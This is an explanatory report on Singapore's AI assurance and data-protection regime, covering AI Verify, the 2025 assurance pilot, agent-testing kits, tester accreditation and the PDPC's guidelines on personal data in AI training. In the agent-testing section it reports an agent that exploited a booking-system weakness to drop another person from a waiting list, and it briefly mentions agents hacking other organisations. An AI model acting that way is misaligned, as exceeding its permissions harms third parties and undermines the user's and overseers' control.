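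A single AI Verify check on accountability corresponds to two NIST categories, according to a post on Josh Lee Kok Thong's FPF author page, so the two frameworks do not match one-to-one. NIST's framework is for managing risk, while AI Verify is for testing a system and the practices around it. IMDA and NIST added a crosswalk for generative AI in May 2025, and the AI Verify Foundation has published another for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

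These mappings save companies paperwork, but all of these frameworks are voluntary. A mapping to binding law would save more. The Future of Privacy Forum argued in 2023 that AI Verify's success would depend on its relevance to laws such as the EU's AI Act, but the AI Verify Foundation's resource library lists no mapping to that Act.

### The 2025 assurance pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how to test generative AI in real use. The Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations that had built or deployed applications worked with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. Every application had to be live or intended for release, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just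 the underlying model. Twelve of the 17 applications served staff inside an organisation, and people checked the output in most cases.

The organisations chose which risks to test. Most cared about accuracy, followed by compliance with their industry's rules and by content safety. Unfair bias ranked well below these, though it was the main concern for MIND Interview, which makes software for screening job candidates. Its testers compared the tool's results by sex and race.

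Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding suitable test data. Standard public tests were little help in judging, for example, whether a chatbot had answered correctly from a company's internal documents, so testers wrote their own questions, simulated unusual users or tried to provoke failures. Most used both human reviewers and a second language model to judge the answers. The second model is faster and cheaper, but people still need to check its judgments. Leigh Bates of PwC, in an article within the report, warns that a model may be a biased judge if it comes from the same family as the model in the application, although PwC had not seen this happen.

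The testing of Changi General Hospital's application shows why testers may need to look at more than the final answer. The application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. The testing firm SoftServe compared the facts the model extracted with a human expert's version. It then applied the decision rules in the medical guidelines to those facts to see which recommendation should follow. These tests can reveal whether an error came from misreading the report or from misapplying the guidelines. A summary that gives the wrong number of polyps may be useless even if it is good in every other respect, and an overall quality score could hide such an error.

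Most teams ran only a few hundred test cases. If a chatbot passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 questions a day, that would mean up to 100 daily failures. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes in the report that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. The correct figure is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 63%.

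IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the test results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it also meant the pilot produced evidence about testing methods but not about whether the 17 applications were safe.

A permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed the pilot. Roy Choudhury (2026) reports in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* that the programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, including AI agents, by May 2026. That count starts in February 2025, so it appears to include the pilot. If it does, the sandbox added only about 13 applications in its first year. Cost may be one reason. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval said after the pilot that testing was too expensive and complex for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets.

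### Testing agents and accrediting testers

On 14 October 2026, IMDA released a second starter kit, for AI agents. Companies identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) illustrates why the logs matter with the case of a user in Australia who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could miss this. The kit therefore also covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

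IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google had disclosed months earlier that its agents had hacked other organisations. That experience is relevant, but Google also has an interest in how strict the tests are. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for safety risks, also contributed.

On the same day, the Foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed as testers in the 2025 pilot. After the pilot, AIDX representatives had called for common standards, and Resaro representatives for formal accreditation. The Foundation assesses firms against guidelines such as IMDA's first starter kit, which was developed alongside the pilot, so the five firms had early experience of the methods that now count as good practice. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's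 chief executive, has encouraged other experienced firms to apply.

Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). It applies to the testing firm and does not certify the AI systems it tests. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that an assessment does not cover changes to a system or risks that emerge after the test. If a developer updates the model behind a bank's chatbot a week later, the bank must decide whether to pay for another test.

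## Personal data law and the PDPC's guidance

AI Verify and the model frameworks are voluntary, but a company must comply with the PDPA whenever it trains or runs an AI system on personal data. By default, the Act requires the company to tell people why it wants their data and get their consent. The purpose must also be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

### Consent and its exceptions

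Consent doesn't have to be explicit. Under "deemed consent by notification", a company tells people about a new purpose for using their data and gives them a reasonable period to object, and the law treats those who stay silent as having agreed. The company must also assess the likely effect on individuals and reduce the risks.

Four exceptions let a company do without consent altogether, and each has its own conditions.

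| Exception | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available data | Collecting, using or disclosing the data | The data is generally available to the public |
| Legitimate interests | Collecting or using data for a lawful interest of the company or someone else | The interest outweighs any adverse effect on the person; the company assesses and reduces the risks, and discloses that it relies on this exception |
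| Business improvement | Using data the company already holds lawfully to improve or develop products, run its operations better, or understand and serve customers | The company could not reasonably achieve the purpose without identifiable data; a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate |
| Research | Using data for research, or sharing it for joint research | The research needs identifiable data and has a clear public benefit; the results do not affect decisions about the person or identify them when published; for sharing, asking for consent is impracticable |

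The business improvement exception is the most convenient for a company with many customers. It has no separate balancing test, so the customer's interests are considered only under the reasonable-person condition. The company also usually doesn't have to disclose that it is relying on the exception, so customers who don't know about the use can hardly object to it.

The PDPC explains how it reads these provisions in advisory guidelines. Its *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision* (2024) state that they bind neither the PDPC nor anyone else, and that the Act prevails if the two conflict. Departing from the guidelines is therefore not in itself a breach of the Act, but they still matter in practice because the PDPC also enforces the Act. In *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), the law firm Rajah &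 Tann Asia expects the PDPC's newer guidelines on generative AI to play a key role in deciding whether a company has breached its duties.

### The 2024 guidelines

The 2024 PDPC guidelines deal with systems that make recommendations, predictions or decisions. They cover developing these systems, deploying them to consumers, and procuring them from a service provider.

A company developing an AI system can train it on personal data with consent or under the business improvement or research exception. The PDPC's examples of business improvement include a social media feed based on users' browsing history and a tool that makes a first selection of job candidates. The company should consider whether personal data makes the system more effective, whether it could build the system another way at reasonable cost, and what is common practice in its industry. The last factor is somewhat circular,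 because training on identifiable data becomes easier to justify as more companies do it.

The same exception can cover testing. To check a system for bias, for example, a company may need to know whether its data represents people of different races or religions. The research exception suits work without a product plan. It also lets unrelated companies share data for a joint project.

The Act does not apply to anonymised data, meaning data with no serious possibility that someone could re-identify the people in it. The PDPC encourages companies to anonymise where they can, but accepts that this may make a model less accurate. A company that chooses to use personal data instead should record its reasons and have suitably senior managers make the decision. It should also guard against attacks that extract training data from a finished model.

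Once consumers use the system, the company generally needs their consent to process their data. The PDPC suggests telling them what the feature does, what types of data it uses, why that data is relevant, and which details most influence the result. A video service might say in a pop-up that it recommends films based on viewing history, and explain in its privacy policy that films watched to the end count most. For fraud detection, a company can rely on legitimate interests instead of consent.

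The PDPC wants the amount of detail to reflect the risk to the person, but its own examples don't follow this well. The video service's users get a pop-up and a choice, while a bank that uses AI to help assess credit card applications gives its explanation only to applicants who ask, even though a refused application matters more than a poor film recommendation.

At the procurement stage, the guidelines cover service providers that build bespoke systems with a client's data. These providers are "data intermediaries", which must secure the data and not keep it longer than necessary. The PDPC recommends that providers record where training data came from and how it has changed, so that the client can work out what a breach affected. The client remains primarily responsible for complying with the Act. This part does not cover companies that sell off-the-shelf AI products.

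The PDPC consulted on a draft from 18 July to 31 August 2023 and received seven responses. *Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024) explains that the PDPC added the guidance on legitimate interests because respondents asked for it. One respondent, fearing that companies would blame the algorithm, proposed stating that organisations are fully responsible for what their AI systems decide and produce. The PDPC rejected this because it considered liability beyond data protection to be outside the Act. Its legal point is sound, though it left the respondent's concern to general law.

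Some feedback then criticised the PDPC's response for not sufficiently addressing or reflecting comments in the consultation. The PDPC published an addendum with further answers in April 2024, according to its *Public Consultation for the Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2023). The PDPC had received only seven submissions, so it could have answered them fully the first time.

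The guidelines also left out generative AI, which the PDPC was still studying (Data Protection Report, *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data*, 2024).

### Paulger on three sources of training data

Two months later, Paulger's report examined how the PDPA might apply to generative AI. He divided training data by source: web pages, users' prompts, and datasets a company already holds. The source affects whether the company can ask for consent and which exceptions are available.

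Suppose a furniture retailer further trains an existing language model to make a shopping chatbot. For training data, it uses product reviews and forum posts copied from the web, questions that customers type into the chatbot, and five years of its own orders and service emails.

The retailer cannot realistically get consent from everyone named in the web pages, but Paulger expects organisations to have little difficulty using the exception for publicly available data instead. The retailer only needs to show that the reviews were generally available when it collected them, and doesn't have to check again before training.

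China also has an exception for public data, but Paulger considers it harder to use. It allows only reasonable processing, excludes sensitive data, and does not apply if the person refuses or if the processing may significantly affect their rights. He argues that a developer would struggle to rule out such an effect, because chatbots have produced defamatory falsehoods about real people, including ChatGPT output that wrongly described an Australian mayor as having been jailed for bribery. Singapore's exception is easier for developers to use partly because it gives less protection to the people whose data they use.

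The retailer could also argue that improving its chatbot is a legitimate interest. Paulger thinks this argument is possible in principle, but the retailer would have to show that the benefit outweighs the effect on the people concerned. He says companies may not want to take the legal risk without guidance from the authorities. Safeguards against harmful output would strengthen their case. The 2024 PDPC guidelines had just explained the legitimate interests exception using the detection of illegal activity, where the public benefit is much clearer than in improving a furniture retailer's chatbot.

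Consent is easier to get for prompts, because the retailer is already in contact with the customers who write them. It can ask for express consent or use deemed consent by notification, and Paulger again lists legitimate interests as an alternative. He notes that foreign regulators' decisions on ChatGPT stressed informed consent and a way to opt out. Consent works less well if a customer types in a friend's name and address for a delivery, since the friend has not agreed.

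Whether the retailer can train the chatbot on the orders and emails depends on why it collected them. If customers gave their details to receive a sofa, training a chatbot is a new purpose, so the retailer must obtain fresh consent, anonymise the data or find an exception. Paulger lists exceptions for legitimate interests, business improvement and research. Research fits poorly because a sales chatbot has no clear public benefit. Business improvement is more promising, but the retailer would have to show that it could not reasonably train the chatbot on anonymised emails. That may be difficult, since a chatbot doesn't need customers' names to learn how to answer questions about late deliveries.

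### Memorised data, accuracy and erasure

Even if an organisation has a lawful ground for training a model on personal data, the model may "memorise" parts of its training data and reproduce them, either by accident or in response to a prompt designed to extract them. If the retailer's chatbot reveals a customer's address, the retailer may have failed in its duty to protect personal data. Paulger adds that such a disclosure could count as a data breach. The retailer would have to notify the PDPC within three days of concluding that the breach was likely to cause significant harm or was large in scale.

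Singapore's first AI-related data breach exposed the email addresses of nearly 100,000 customers of the food retailer Bee Cheng Hiang. The PDPC blamed human error in developing email distribution code with an AI tool, according to CNA's *Nearly 100,000 Bee Cheng Hiang customers' email addresses exposed* (2026).

The Act only requires a company to make reasonable efforts to ensure that personal data is accurate if the company is likely to use the data to make a decision about the person or to disclose it to another organisation. This duty would apply more clearly to a bank's credit model than to a shopping chatbot that repeats an old mistake about a reviewer.

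People in Singapore can ask to see and correct their personal data, but Paulger finds no right to have it erased, unlike in China, Japan and South Korea. This right would be hard to apply to a trained model because a developer cannot easily locate one person's data within it. The retailer's stored emails don't present that technical obstacle, so the missing right matters more for them. A customer can still withdraw consent, and the retailer must stop keeping personal data that it no longer has a purpose for, but neither rule lets the customer demand deletion at any time.

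Because of these uncertainties, Paulger wanted authorities to explain how existing law applies to generative AI. Companies cannot easily tell how terms such as "legitimate interest" apply to it. He thought guidance would be especially useful in data protection, where regulators already had powers to act. When he made the recommendation, only Japan and South Korea had issued such guidance.

### The 2026 guidelines on generative AI

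The PDPC published draft guidelines on generative AI on 2 June 2026 and consulted on them until 1 July. Forty organisations responded, according to Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026). PDPC (2026) announced the final guidelines on 20 July. Like the 2024 guidelines, they are advisory.

The PDPC confirms Paulger's reading for web pages that anyone can open without restriction. It is more cautious about data behind a "digital barrier", such as a paywall or login, though a barrier does not automatically make data private. According to Rahmat Lim's *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), the company must consider why the barrier exists, whom it keeps out, how many steps it takes to get past it, and whether the same data is freely available elsewhere. The retailer has a better argument for copying posts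 from a forum that anyone can join for free than from one that admits only verified members. In doubtful cases, it must record its reasoning and show the record to the PDPC on request.

Organisations and individuals who post personal data online and don't want others to scrape it should put up barriers themselves. But this helps only people who control the website. Someone who left a review on another company's page has to rely on that company to do so.

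The PDPC groups Paulger's other two sources, prompts and existing records, together as "user data". If the retailer needs consent to train on either, it must give customers an "AI-specific notification" that states this purpose. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that a general statement about "new product development" is not enough for large-scale training or fine-tuning. The PDPC encourages companies to describe what the model does, which data they will use and how, and how people can refuse or withdraw consent.

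According to Lee (2026), in *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*, the PDPC gives two main reasons for the proposal. Generative models could expose or reconstruct sensitive data, and companies might use customers' data to train services the customers never expected, such as financial profiling.

Rahmat Lim and Baker McKenzie both explain that companies must issue AI-specific notices where they need consent to use personal data. Their reading fits the law better than news reports that make the rule sound stricter, because advisory guidelines cannot remove an exception that Parliament put in the Act. Tabla's *AI-Specific Notifications Mandatory for Firms Using Personal Data to Train AI models* (2026) describes the notices as mandatory. Lee (2026), in *When must firms inform customers about using their personal data*, writes that a bank training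 an AI assistant on customer data will need to issue one.

How often customers receive a notice therefore depends heavily on the business improvement exception. The retailer could argue that a chatbot for its own customers is a new service and needs no consent. It would have a weaker case if it licensed the model to other shops. In a similar example, Lee explains that an online marketplace would need a separate AI-specific notification if it used its customers' purchase histories to train a model for sale.

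Tabla also reports that companies may not refuse to serve customers who say no to AI training. Lee describes a narrower rule, under which a company may not demand consent beyond what is reasonable as a condition of service. The lawyer Toh Ming Min suggests that an AI assistant that handles insurance claims might have no real value without the customer's data.

The guidelines also separate the duties of companies that provide models, companies that build systems on them and companies that deploy those systems. Deployers are primarily responsible for choosing a system that complies with the Act. One company can have several roles, as the retailer would if it both trained and deployed its chatbot.

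There is still no right to erasure. Access and correction rights apply to data used in training, but the PDPC acknowledges the technical difficulties. The retailer could correct a customer's address in a database that the chatbot consults. If the model has learned the wrong address, the retailer can filter it from the chatbot's answers until better methods of removal exist. The PDPC also encourages companies to remove personal data, including inaccurate data, from their training datasets before the next training run.

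### Critics and supporters

The most detailed objections came from BSA (2026), a trade association for business software companies whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. It argued that the draft in effect treated all generative AI training as needing consent and said too little about the exceptions. BSA saw training as only a means to some further purpose and argued that safeguards should depend on the risks of that purpose, which are lower for drafting emails than for giving medical advice. It also argued that detailed notices for every model would tire people until they stopped reading them.

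BSA's strongest example is a security company that trains a system on network records to detect attacks. The records may contain personal data by chance, and asking everyone for consent would be impossible. But the example mainly supports clearer guidance on legitimate interests, since the PDPC already accepts that ground for detecting fraud. In its wider argument, BSA also overlooks a risk that comes from the training data. An email assistant trained on patients' letters could leak their contents even if the assistant's purpose is harmless.

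ACT, which represents small technology developers, was more supportive. In *PDPC Consultation on Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), it praised the PDPC for clarifying existing law instead of creating a new regime. It agreed that general notices are insufficient for large-scale training, but opposed requiring a new notice each time someone uses an AI product. It also asked the PDPC to set expectations that small companies could meet, for example by letting them refer customers to the model provider's documents.

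Both associations disliked a proposed best practice for scraping. Under it, a company that wanted data from behind a digital barrier would first notify the organisation controlling it, which could then refuse access. BSA said this would in effect let the website's operator decide whether the legal exception applied. ACT worried about the burden on small developers with many sources, and suggested that obeying a site's machine-readable instructions to web crawlers should be enough. Rahmat Lim and Rajah & Tann mention the written record in their summaries of the final guidelines, but not this notice.

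The PDPC made some changes, adding examples of digital barriers and illustrations of when data is publicly available, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. It also clarified that notices need no standard format, as long as they allow meaningful consent. But it kept the AI-specific notification, which BSA had wanted it to limit according to risk.
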